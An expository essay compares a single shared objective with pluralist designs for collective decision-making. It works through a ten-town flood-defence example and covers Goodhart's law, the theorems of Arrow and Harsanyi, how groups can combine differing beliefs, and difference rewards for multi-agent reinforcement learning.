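# One Shared Objective or Many Disagreeing Groups: Comparing Designs for Collective Decision-Making

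## What a collective can share and how it can fail

In collective decision-making, many people, organisations or machines, each with part of the relevant knowledge, reach a joint result. Juries, parliaments, stock exchanges and swarms of robots all do this. Designs for collective decision-making differ in what their members share. Some use a shared objective, which is a single goal or measure, such as national income or total welfare, by which members are supposed to judge every decision. In pluralist designs, groups decide by their own goals and beliefs, need not agree with one another, and share only rules for exchange and for settling disputes.

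*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes collective intelligence as processing distributed information effectively to reach common goals. Because no member holds all of the information, some rule has to combine, or aggregate, the pieces. The rule may be explicit, as in a majority vote or when African buffalo stand up and face the grazing ground they prefer. It may also be implicit, as when each fish in a school adjusts to its neighbours and the school follows a temperature gradient that no single fish can sense.

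The meaning of "common goals" is not fully settled. Later in the same paper, Yang and Sandberg allow that members may want different outcomes, again using the fish as their example. But a school has to end up swimming in one direction, and towns or churches often have no such need. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new governance models for technology, includes goal-setting in the ability itself, which it describes as a group's capacity to "construct and cooperate towards shared goals". Neither wording easily covers groups that never settle on a goal.

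Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, measure what a group gains by working together as what it achieves minus what its members could achieve alone, after allowing for the attention, energy and other resources used. Members with different goals can each make this comparison by their own standard. Leonard and Levin expect an animal that cooperates in nature to do better than it would alone. In an engineered system, however, the designer may care only about total performance, and some members may end up worse off.

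They also stress a trade-off between stability and flexibility. A group should ignore irrelevant fluctuations but still respond to important signals, even weak or rare ones. In one model of starling flocks, robustness per neighbour watched was highest when each bird followed six or seven others, the same number that observers had inferred from real flocks. But this habit may slow the flock's reaction to a predator.

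### Ten towns on one river

If ten towns had to choose flood defences, the first design would have them adopt a common measure of damage, the total expected cost of flooding per year, in pounds, across all ten. A river board would rank every proposed scheme by the damage avoided per pound spent, then fund schemes from the top down until the money ran out.

Under the second design, each town raises its own money and makes its own decisions. The port builds its quay higher. A market town spends more on protecting its medieval centre than any damage estimate would justify, and a village upstream keeps its meadows and puts up with wet cellars. If one town's wall sends water into the next town's streets, a river court sets the compensation.

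The common measure has the advantage that the diverted water shows up in the sum, since the neighbour's damage is part of it. Its weakness is the small place with little to lose in pounds. England has a version of this problem: NFU's *New report highlights deteriorating flood defences*, from the farmers' union, relays a parliamentary committee's concern that communities of fewer than 100 houses lose out, although a flood can devastate them. Local choice lets the village set its own priorities and leaves it to find the money. (Whether anyone can add ten towns' preferences into one ranking at all is a further problem, on which economists have proved impossibility theorems.)

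### Goals, information, rules and decision rights

The two designs differ in several respects at once. A collective can share, or leave local, any of the following:

- goals, meaning what the members are trying to bring about;
- information, meaning what they know and what they can see of one another's results;
- rules for conflict, meaning the procedure when their actions collide;
- decision rights, meaning the authority to settle a given question, whoever supplied the goal or the information.

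A collective can share one of these without sharing the rest. The river board could keep the damage measure as a shared goal but let each town choose its own scheme. Or the towns could keep ten separate goals and let one arbitrator choose the schemes, trying to give each town some of what it wants.

| Arrangement | Goal | Information | Rules for conflict | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Shared | Pooled | Shared | Central |
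| Firm with independent branches | Shared | Partly pooled | Shared | Mostly local |
| Robots spreading out over an area | Shared | From nearest neighbours | Built into each robot | Local |
| Traders in a prediction market | Separate | Pooled through the price | Shared | Local |
| Rival churches under one law | Separate | Mostly separate | Shared | Local |

Leonard and Levin describe a rule that lets robots monitor a region without a central controller. Each robot works out which locations are closer to it than to any other robot, then moves to the centre of that patch. The team settles into good coverage even though no robot has a map of the whole region. In air traffic control, by contrast, one unit can see and direct all the aircraft. Leonard and Levin warn that central control becomes resource-intensive in large systems and works less well when communication is unreliable or the central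 unit fails.

In the firm, head office sets a profit target and branch managers decide how to meet it. The churches have no common goal, and each may regard the others' teaching as a danger to souls, but they share a law of toleration and the civil courts. John Stuart Mill doubted that such rules were enough on their own. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that religious freedom had hardly been realised anywhere except where religious indifference "added its weight to the scale". If he was right, shared rules are most secure among people who do not care much about their differences, which is a problem for pluralist arrangements among people who do.

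England's actual flood defences mix the columns in another way. The Environment Agency, county councils, drainage boards, highways authorities and water companies all hold some decision rights under a headline national target. According to the National Audit Office's *Resilience to flooding* (2023), the agency expected projects led by other authorities to deliver 49% of the target and considered these riskier because it had less direct control over them.

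### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People in the ten towns value dry homes, working shops and not being afraid of rain. "Expected annual damage in pounds" is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for these things but that nobody values for its own sake. The Collective Intelligence Project makes a similar complaint about markets, which in its view reduce complex values to cost, profit or share price.

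Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Some of the effect is arithmetic. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a simple model in which a score is the true value plus an independent error. Picking the highest score therefore selects partly for value and partly for lucky error. If ρ² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value, then on average only that share of the apparent gain is real.

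Suppose the board's candidate schemes avoid £10 million of damage each on average. True values vary around that average with a standard deviation of £3 million, estimation errors have a standard deviation of £4 million, and both follow a bell curve. Then ρ² = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the scores have a standard deviation of £5 million. The board funds the scheme with the best score, with these average results:

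| Schemes compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £17.7m | £12.8m | £4.9m |
| 100 | £22.5m | £14.5m | £8.0m |
| 1,000 | £26.2m | £15.8m | £10.4m |

Searching harder still helps, since the true value rises down the table, but the score becomes a less and less accurate measure of how much it has helped. *Photons = Tokens* calls the shortfall "pure gaming", which seems too strong because nobody in the model cheats.

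The result depends on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If a misplaced decimal point occasionally multiplies a scheme's claimed benefit by a hundred, and the river board compares enough proposals, the winner will nearly always be one with this error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. The kind of effect stays the same when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are rare, but they construct a case with frequent large gaps in which over-optimisation occurs.

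People also change what they do once they are judged by a measure, and flood protection in England offers evidence. The government told the Environment Agency to better protect 300,000 homes between 2015 and 2021. The National Audit Office's *Managing flood risk* reported that the agency had reached 242,000 by late 2020. Yet the agency estimated that the number of properties with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding had fallen by only about 50,000 since 2016. That estimate is uncertain because the method changed, but some gap was to be expected. The count of better-protected homes did not subtract homes that had lost protection through new building, climate change or worn-out defences. It also left out farmland and infrastructure.

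As the deadline approached, the agency sped up some projects so that their homes would count towards the target. One was the Boston Barrier in Lincolnshire, which the agency phased so that 13,000 properties fell inside the target period. In 2023 the National Audit Office found that the barrier's final completion was more than four years late and its cost had risen from £124 million to £184 million. The agency had also accelerated 19 of its 55 largest projects in the next programme. Of those 19, 68% were heading for overspends of at least a quarter, compared with 28% of the rest. The accelerated projects may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that acceleration caused the overspends. But the agency itself said that hurried business cases had missed some of the extra costs.

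The government has since changed the proxy. Hardy (2026), a statement by the minister responsible for floods, replaces "properties better protected" with "properties benefiting", which also counts properties that maintenance keeps from greater risk. Because the new count is broader, its first target of 70,000 properties can't be compared directly with the old totals. *Flooding Interventions* (2026), a January debate in Hansard, describes four measures for the new programme. The first covers damage avoided to property, infrastructure and agriculture, which is close to the ten towns' common measure.

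Letting each community choose for itself does not get rid of proxies. A town council that judges its engineer by metres of wall built has the same problem on a smaller scale, though neighbouring towns may use a different measure.

### Dogma, lock-in and fragmentation

**Dogma** is a belief or goal that a collective has stopped testing, although its members could find evidence against it. Under the common measure, the river board might keep using a decades-old damage formula without ever comparing its forecasts with what floods cost. Under local choice, a town might dredge its stretch of river every spring because it always has, without reading the flood records of a neighboring town that doesn't dredge. All ten towns could even hold the same untested belief without a board imposing it.

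**Lock-in** is a state that a collective can no longer leave, even if its members later want to. Suppose the towns build high walls because these score best on the common measure, and builders then put up thousands of houses behind them. Removing the walls would flood the houses. Local choice can also cause lock-in. One town's wall raises the water for the next, which builds its own, and so on down the river. All ten towns might prefer to flood the upstream meadows instead, but none can lower its wall first, and the meadows may by then have houses on them.

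Leonard and Levin describe a milder form of this in models of migrating animals, where a group loses the ability to migrate once the costs pass a certain point. The group can regain it, but bringing costs back to that point is not enough; they have to fall further. Physicists call this hysteresis.

**Fragmentation** is the loss of groups' ability to learn from one another, settle conflicts or act together. It could happen among independent towns whose river court has lapsed and whose flood maps no longer match. It can also happen under a common measure, if towns competing for the board's money hide their records and contest every figure. In England, a committee of MPs found the flood system fragmented and reactive, according to a summary of the Environmental Audit Committee's *Flood resilience in England* (2025), even though the national programme had for years used a count of protected properties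 as its headline measure. A system can have many responsible bodies without being fragmented. In a polycentric system, several formally independent centres of decision still take account of one another.

Dogma, lock-in and fragmentation can occur separately. A council that has never questioned its dredging but could stop it next spring has a dogma without lock-in. If towns all know their walls were a mistake but cannot afford to remove them, they are locked in but not dogmatic. Ten towns with well-tested beliefs and defences that are easy to change are still fragmented if an upstream town has no way to warn those downstream.

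Whether a long agreement is dogma depends on whether someone has the means and a reason to look for contrary evidence, and whether a bad result would change the decision. The ten towns may have used the same type of pump for thirty years because an engineer tries it against its rivals every winter and it keeps winning. Mill worried that doctrines which don't face this kind of test remain in the mind as "dead beliefs". England's flood target was not a dogma by this test, since auditors attacked it in public and ministers replaced it, although that took more than five years.

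Disagreement can also help a collective. If four towns build walls, three restore wetlands and three raise their houses on stilts, and all publish their results, every town can learn from methods it did not try. Leonard and Levin describe a model in which stable disagreement is useful because it spreads members over different tasks without anyone assigning them. They also point to cases where sharing too much information about the best-known option leads a group to explore too little. Towns that agree not to read one another's reports for five years, so that they try different things, have not fragmented, because they can still read the reports afterwards. It is harder for towns to learn from one another later if they measured their floods from different zero points and did not record what those were.

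## Adding individual preferences into one measure

The river board in the ten towns could rank flood schemes because everyone had accepted damage in pounds as the measure. Many collectives have no such measure. Their members want different things, and anyone who wants the whole collective to follow one objective has to build it from those preferences. Rankings alone don't provide enough information for a rule to do this without contradicting itself or simply adopting one member's wishes. A rule can avoid both problems if it uses numbers for the strength of each preference, provided that someone decides how to compare one member's numbers with another's.

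### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three groups of towns, equal in size, must choose one policy for the whole river.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Walls | Wetlands | Dredging |
| Middle | Wetlands | Dredging | Walls |
| Downstream | Dredging | Walls | Wetlands |

Two of the three groups prefer walls to wetlands, and two prefer wetlands to dredging. A consistent ranking would then put walls above dredging, but two groups prefer dredging to walls, which makes the majority preference a cycle. If the board votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the voting order chooses the policy.

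The economist Kenneth Arrow began with this paradox in 1950. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether some rule other than majority voting could turn individual rankings into a social ranking that covers every pair of options and never goes in a circle. He set five conditions:

1. **Range.** The rule produces a social ranking for every set of individual rankings that might occur, including awkward ones like those in the table.
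2. **Positive response.** If walls already rank above wetlands for society, and walls then rise in someone's ranking while nothing else changes, walls stay above wetlands.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social choice between two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow's example is an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their lists. Striking out the dead candidate's name should not change which of the survivors wins.
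4. **No imposed results.** No pair of options has an order that holds whatever the members want.
5. **No dictator.** There is no member whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others prefer.

Points systems break the independence condition. In one of Arrow's examples, three voters each give four, three, two and one points to four candidates in order of preference. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points against 8 for z. But if y drops out, x and z tie, although every voter ranked y below x.

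Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions. Rows of the table above illustrate his argument for two members. He first shows that conditions 2, 3 and 4 imply unanimity, meaning that if both members prefer one option to another, so does society. Suppose that society sides with the upstream group, which prefers walls to wetlands, over the middle group, which prefers wetlands to walls. Both groups prefer wetlands to dredging, so society does too. Society must then prefer walls to dredging, although the middle group prefers the opposite. By independence, upstream wins every disagreement over walls and dredging. Repeating the step with other rankings extends upstream's power to every pair of options, which makes it a dictator.

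To avoid this, society would have to call a tie whenever two members disagree about a pair. The upstream and downstream groups disagree about walls and dredging, and about wetlands and dredging, so both pairs would be ties. Walls and wetlands must then tie as well. But both groups prefer walls to wetlands, so by unanimity society prefers walls, which is a contradiction.

Under the theorem, a board can still choose a policy by voting, but it can't always claim that the policy came top of a consistent social ranking. Sometimes the members' preferences are orderly enough to avoid this problem. For example, if the only question is how high to build one wall, and each group likes a height less the further it is from its own ideal, majority voting among the three groups produces no circle.

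### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow assumed that utility cannot be measured in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so his rules could use only the order of each member's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi dropped this restriction in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem has two main premises and concerns prospects, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities.

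One assumption is that each member, and society too, ranks prospects as expected utility theory requires. The ranking must cover all prospects and have no cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others must never change which is better, and small enough changes in probability must not cause sudden jumps in value. Anyone who ranks prospects this way can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, and judge a prospect by the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If upstream has no preference between wetlands for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of walls and a 10% chance of dredging, then its utility for wetlands is 0.9 on a scale where walls are 1 and dredging is 0.

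The other premise is the Pareto condition. If two prospects are equally good for every member of society, they are equally good for society. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for society.

These premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Its example divides fruit between two people, but the same steps work for a port and a village that may each get a full flood scheme, a partial one or none.

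Each town scores a full scheme at 1 and no scheme at 0. The port scores a partial scheme at 0.6, and the village scores one at 0.3. The board uses its own scale, scoring full schemes for both towns at 1 and no scheme for either at 0. Suppose it scores a full scheme for the port alone at 0.7 and one for the village alone at 0.3.

What should the board's score be if both towns get partial schemes? Compare two coin tosses:

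- In the joint toss, heads gives both towns a partial scheme and tails gives neither anything.
- In the split toss, heads gives the port alone a partial scheme and tails gives the village alone one.

Each town has a 50% chance of a partial scheme in either toss, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. The port finds a partial scheme as good as a 60% chance of a full one, so a partial scheme for the port alone scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A partial scheme for the village alone scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The split toss is worth half of 0.42 plus half of 0.09. The joint toss is worth half of the score the board is looking for, so that score must be 0.42 + 0.09 = 0.51.

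In general, society's utility is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where each U is a member's utility and each w is that member's weight. Harsanyi's original premise covered only indifference, so it allowed zero or negative weights. The stronger condition used here makes every weight positive.

Under the formula, a group can have one consistent objective, but it is made entirely of the members' utilities, with no term for the group itself. Harsanyi meant to exclude what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". A river authority that follows his theorem can protect a medieval bridge because people care about it, but not because the river valley has an interest of its own.

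Harsanyi's result does not contradict Arrow's, because a weighted sum uses information that Arrow's rules ignore. Suppose the three river groups have these utilities and the board gives them equal weight:

| Group | Walls | Wetlands | Dredging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Downstream | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **1.9** | **1.2** |

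The totals rank wetlands first, then walls, then dredging, with no cycle. If the upstream group's score for wetlands were 0.1 instead of 0.9, every group's ranking would stay the same, but the total for wetlands would fall to 1.1 and walls would win. This violates Arrow's independence condition, because the collective choice between walls and wetlands changes even though no group's ranking does.

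Cardinal utilities (numbers whose differences carry information) do not by themselves avoid Arrow's theorem. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if the rule is not allowed to compare one member's units of utility with another's. Harsanyi also asked for less than Arrow, who wanted a single rule for every set of preferences that might arise. Harsanyi took one fixed set of preferences and showed what form society's utility must have.

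### Who sets the weights

The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Downstream could multiply all its numbers by three without changing its choices, but the totals would then be 2.5 for walls, 1.9 for wetlands and 3.2 for dredging, and dredging would win. Any of the three policies can win with suitable positive weights, because each is some group's favourite. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) makes the more general point that, if members' preferences are diverse enough, some weighted sum, perhaps with negative weights, can reproduce any expected-utility ranking of the options. In that case, Harsanyi's premises alone give a planner very little guidance on what to choose.

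A simple remedy is to score each member's best option 1 and worst option 0, as the table does. But this brings back the problem of the dead candidate. If dredging, the option with the lowest total, becomes illegal and the board rescales the other two, their order reverses, with walls scoring 2 and wetlands 1.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from a condition stronger than Pareto indifference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get a similar result from impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But this principle requires levels of well-being to be comparable between people. In their view, Harsanyi's theorem neither assumes nor proves that such comparisons make sense. Harsanyi argued that a rational and impartial person has to act as if these comparisons made sense, just as a rational person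 facing uncertainty has to act as if every hypothesis had a probability.

Many economists reject comparisons of well-being between people. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends them, partly with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who used the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that if each such increase counts equally, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same rise in income. They also consider asking how many people's smaller benefits would equal one person's larger benefit, as health economists do, but this method assumes that benefits add up across people. Interpersonal comparisons may still be good enough for practical use. Few people doubt that a flooded bedroom is worse than a wet lawn, whoever owns them. But calculating a weighted sum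 also requires deciding how many wet lawns are as bad as one flooded bedroom, which is much harder.

The planner also has to decide which preferences to count. Arrow noted that there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and his "extreme distaste for the existence of heathenism in Central Africa". Leaving out the second is a value judgement. If a collective with rival churches counts distaste for other people's worship, closing a small congregation could raise the total because a large one dislikes it.

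### Groups that disagree about the facts

In the proof, both towns agree that the coin is fair. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes that members agree on probabilities and fails when they use subjective ones. Members of real groups often disagree about what a policy will do.

Suppose two towns, A and B, are considering a joint relief channel. It will shift the river towards one bank, but nobody knows which. In outcome x, A gains 10 and B loses 12. In outcome y, A loses 12 and B gains 10. Each town assigns a probability of 0.9 to the outcome in which it gains.

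| Town | Outcome x | Outcome y | Expected by the town itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −12 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = +7.8 |
| B | −12 | +10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = +7.8 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **−2** | |

Both towns vote for the channel, even though their combined loss is 2 units whichever way the river moves. Each town approves only if it thinks the outcome that benefits it is more than 12/22 (about 55%) likely. They could not both approve if they shared one set of probabilities. The total of −2 also depends on the weights. If the board counted A's units at one and a half times B's, x would be worth +3 and y −8, and the channel would be worth digging if x were more than about 73% likely.

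*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice for opposite reasons. Its example is a bridge between a poor country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their backward way of life, and the others want it because they are sure it won't. In a similar example from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), two gentlemen both want to duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning.

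In all these cases, the Pareto condition requires society to endorse the choice its members share, and imposing it leads to an impossibility theorem. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that form the group's beliefs only from members' beliefs and its values only from members' values. If such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must take its beliefs from a single member.

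In 1995 Mongin reached a related result for people who satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which let an observer infer a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices. If society satisfies the same axioms and its members differ enough in beliefs and values, a weak Pareto condition makes one member a dictator over society's probabilities or its utilities. With a strong Pareto condition, no rule exists. The channel example helps show why, since with equal weights no single probability can justify what both towns want. Unequal weights can work in this case, but those same weights will fail for towns with some other combination of stakes and beliefs.

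Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto condition so that society must share a unanimous indifference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. With equal weights, the two towns' beliefs average to a 50% chance of x and the channel scores −2, so society rejects it.

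Averaging beliefs also causes problems. In a case that Mongin describes, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. An observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even. If both people drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black and puts the chance of an even number at 10%, so the average is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that only someone who drew white would give such a low figure. Both balls must have been white, so the number is certainly even. The two people could have worked this out themselves by comparing figures.

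Averaging can also give different results depending on whether it is done before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose a survey of the riverbed gives a result that is nine times as likely under y as under x. If the towns average their beliefs first and then update on the survey, the chance of x falls from 50% to 10%. If each town updates first, A's belief in x falls to 50% and B's to about 1%, so the average is about 26%. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid such inconsistencies only if it adds values but combines beliefs geometrically. To combine beliefs geometrically, the group raises each probability to a power that acts as its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them. In this example, the geometric rule gives 10% in either order.

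Groups with different beliefs can therefore have a consistent objective, but they cannot treat every unanimous choice as binding. They also need a way to settle on probabilities. Futarchy, a proposal to vote on goals and bet on policies, would use a market for this.

### Objections to the premises

Spurious unanimity counts against the Pareto condition itself. In a passage reproduced in *Pareto principle*, the philosopher John Broome rejects the condition as "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what people prefer to what is good overall. He would instead link what is good for each person to what is good overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state Harsanyi's premises in Broome's way, so people's mistakes about the facts don't undermine the theorem. The channel is not good for both towns merely because both expect to gain. But somebody then has to judge what is good for a town, perhaps against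 the town's own opinion.

Another defence is that the Pareto condition may be nearly right. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. This does not help with the channel, which both towns strongly favour.

Mongin also objects to unanimity even when nothing is uncertain. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, and sentimentalists feel the reverse, but both groups think the bridge worthwhile on balance. Mongin holds that an observer has no reason to endorse their agreement. This seems to go too far, because most compromises between groups with different values are of this kind, and nobody in the story is mistaken about what the bridge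 will do.

Other critics accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. The joint toss and the split toss give each town the same odds, but the split toss always leaves one town with a scheme and the other with nothing. Someone who cares about equal results will therefore prefer the joint toss. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the joint toss improves neither town's prospects. This is true, but it will not persuade anyone who values equality for its own sake.

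In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to society's choices. If a board must give a pump to one of two villages with equal need and equal weight, either choice is equally good. The theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the pump to the first village on the list, but most people think the coin is fairer. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that public decisions should meet standards of rationality at least as high as those for private ones. Other defenders, including Broome, count the unfairness as part of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance. This saves the theory, but if defenders can redescribe outcomes whenever it seems to fail, it is hard to say what would count against it.

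Sen also objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe choices between gambles and need not measure well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each would have a total utility of about 4.5, while 10 units for one and none for the other would give about 3.2. The sum of utilities would then favour the equal division, although total well-being is the same. Mongin (1994) argues that a reformulated version of the theorem answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem needs an extra premise to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. The premise is that a gamble is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher. They add that even without this premise, the theorem is informative because it links the right attitude to inequality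 between people to the right attitude to risk within one life.

Both Arrow and Harsanyi take preferences as given, but policies can change them. Once people have built houses behind a wall, they will want to keep the wall, and a new survey will show support for it. Mongin similarly objects that people may form a preference for a bridge without thinking about how it will redirect trade. A defender can reply that the theorems apply to whatever preferences members have, and that a planner can recalculate when these change. That works if the planner's policies don't cause the changes. If each policy produces the preferences that later justify it, recalculating may keep the collective committed to its earlier policies. Some writers would instead count what people would want if they knew more, but someone then has to work out what that is.

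### Consequences for designs with a single objective

Harsanyi's theorem makes a single objective possible for a group that disagrees about values, which readers who know only Arrow's theorem might not expect. But it does not justify any particular objective. Someone has to supply the weights, and often the probabilities too, and the choice of measure may set the weights without anyone noticing. When the river board counts damage in pounds, it can give one £900,000 house as much weight as three £300,000 houses without anyone having voted for that ratio.

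The theorems also do not settle who should hold decision rights, which the towns can keep even under a shared goal. Ten towns with separate goals do not need a social ranking as long as they can resolve their disputes, so Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for them, but they are more exposed to spurious unanimity. If A and B are free to sign a contract for the relief channel, they will sign it and lose 2 between them, unless someone first persuades them to compare their reasons.

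## Learning agents rewarded for one system-wide goal

Once a collective has settled on one objective, each member still has to act on it while seeing only a small part of the whole. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied this problem at NASA for large groups of computer programs, such as those that control network routers or planetary rovers.

In their scheme, a designer fixes a world utility, G, that scores the whole system's behaviour. There is little or no central control. Each program, or agent, uses reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and comes to favour actions that brought high rewards. The agents are selfish, because each learns only to raise its own private utility. The designer has to choose private utilities that lead the agents to produce a high G.

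Governments face a similar problem, but they have to work with the preferences people already have, for example by fining monopolists. The designer of a program can write its preferences from scratch, so Wolpert and Tumer don't need auctions or other devices that give people a reason to be honest about what they want.

### Two nights at a bar

Their main test comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who in 1994 described a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too full. If most people expect a quiet night, they go, and the bar is packed.

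In a small version, twenty agents each choose one of two nights. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/3), which peaks at about 1.10 with three visitors and falls towards zero as attendance grows. G is the sum of the two nights' values. The best split is 3 and 17, which gives a total of about 1.16, nearly all of it from the night with three visitors.

An obvious private utility is an equal share of the night's value, exp(−x/3) per visitor, which is always larger on the emptier night. At the 3–17 split, an agent on the crowded night gets 0.003 but would get 0.264 as the fourth visitor on the quiet night, so it switches. Others follow until the split is 10–10, where no agent gains by switching but G has fallen to about 0.71.

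The equal shares add up to G. An objective can therefore be the sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, and still fall when each member pursues only its own utility. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each seek their own gain damage something they share. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour drivers who slow one another down by all trying to get home quickly.

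### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if, with all the other agents held fixed, whatever raises an agent's private utility also raises G, and the reverse. If z describes what every agent does and gᵢ is agent i's private utility, then for any z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does:

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

Equal shares fail this test. The agent that leaves the crowd of 17 gains, but its move lowers G from 1.16 to 1.13.

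In a factored system, if no agent can gain by changing its own action, no single agent's change can raise G either. A better outcome may still exist, but reaching it would require several agents to change together. Suppose G is 2 when two agents both choose Monday, 3 when both choose Tuesday, and 0 when they choose different days. If both have chosen Monday, neither has a reason to switch alone.

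The simplest factored design rewards every agent with G itself. In a large system, each agent's reward then depends mostly on what the others do. In the bar at 10–10, an agent that switches nights raises G by 0.016. If three other agents happen to leave its night one week, G rises by 0.136. An agent whose reward goes up therefore has little way of knowing whether its own choice contributed.

Wolpert and Tumer measure this with learnability, a ratio of signal to noise:

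learnability of gᵢ = (average size of the change in gᵢ when only agent i's state varies) ÷ (average size of the change in gᵢ when only the other agents' states vary)

A reward that depended only on the agent's own action would be perfectly learnable, but in general it would not be factored. For instance, if G is the product of two agents' numbers, the first agent should raise its number when the second agent's number is positive and lower it when the second's is negative. A reward that ignores the second agent can't reflect this.

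### The difference reward

A better compromise is to pay each agent the difference it makes. From G, the designer subtracts what G would have been with the agent removed, or with its action fixed at some default c:

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i's action replaced by c)

Wolpert and Tumer named this the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Later researchers usually call it a difference reward.

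It is factored because the subtracted term does not contain the agent's actual choice. When agent i alone changes its action, that term stays the same, so Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, a later paper in the same programme, states the general rule that subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own move leaves the system factored.

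This reward is easier to learn from because most of what the other agents do affects both terms and largely cancels. In the bar example, the night the agent did not choose cancels completely. The agent's reward is the value of its own night minus the value that night would have had with one fewer visitor, so the agent only needs to know the attendance on its own night. If three others leave that night when the split is 10–10, the agent's reward changes by 0.042, compared with 0.136 under G. The agent's own switch still changes the reward by 0.016, so the signal is about three times as clear in this comparison.

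At the best split, the rewards are:

| Agent's position | Reward for staying | Reward after switching |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 3 on the quiet night | +0.077 | −0.014 |
| One of the 17 on the crowded night | −0.018 | −0.049 |

At a 3–17 split, no agent gains by switching. At 10–10, an agent gets −0.091 for staying and −0.076 for switching, so the even split is unstable. In this example, agents that move one at a time whenever they can gain will reach 3–17 or 17–3 from any starting point.

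Game theorists also had the idea of rewarding agents for their marginal contribution. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to the wonderful life utility. If G is the total value of the places that a team of robots covers, each robot's reward is the value of the places that no other robot covers. Two robots at the same place get no reward for it, which gives one of them a reason to go elsewhere.

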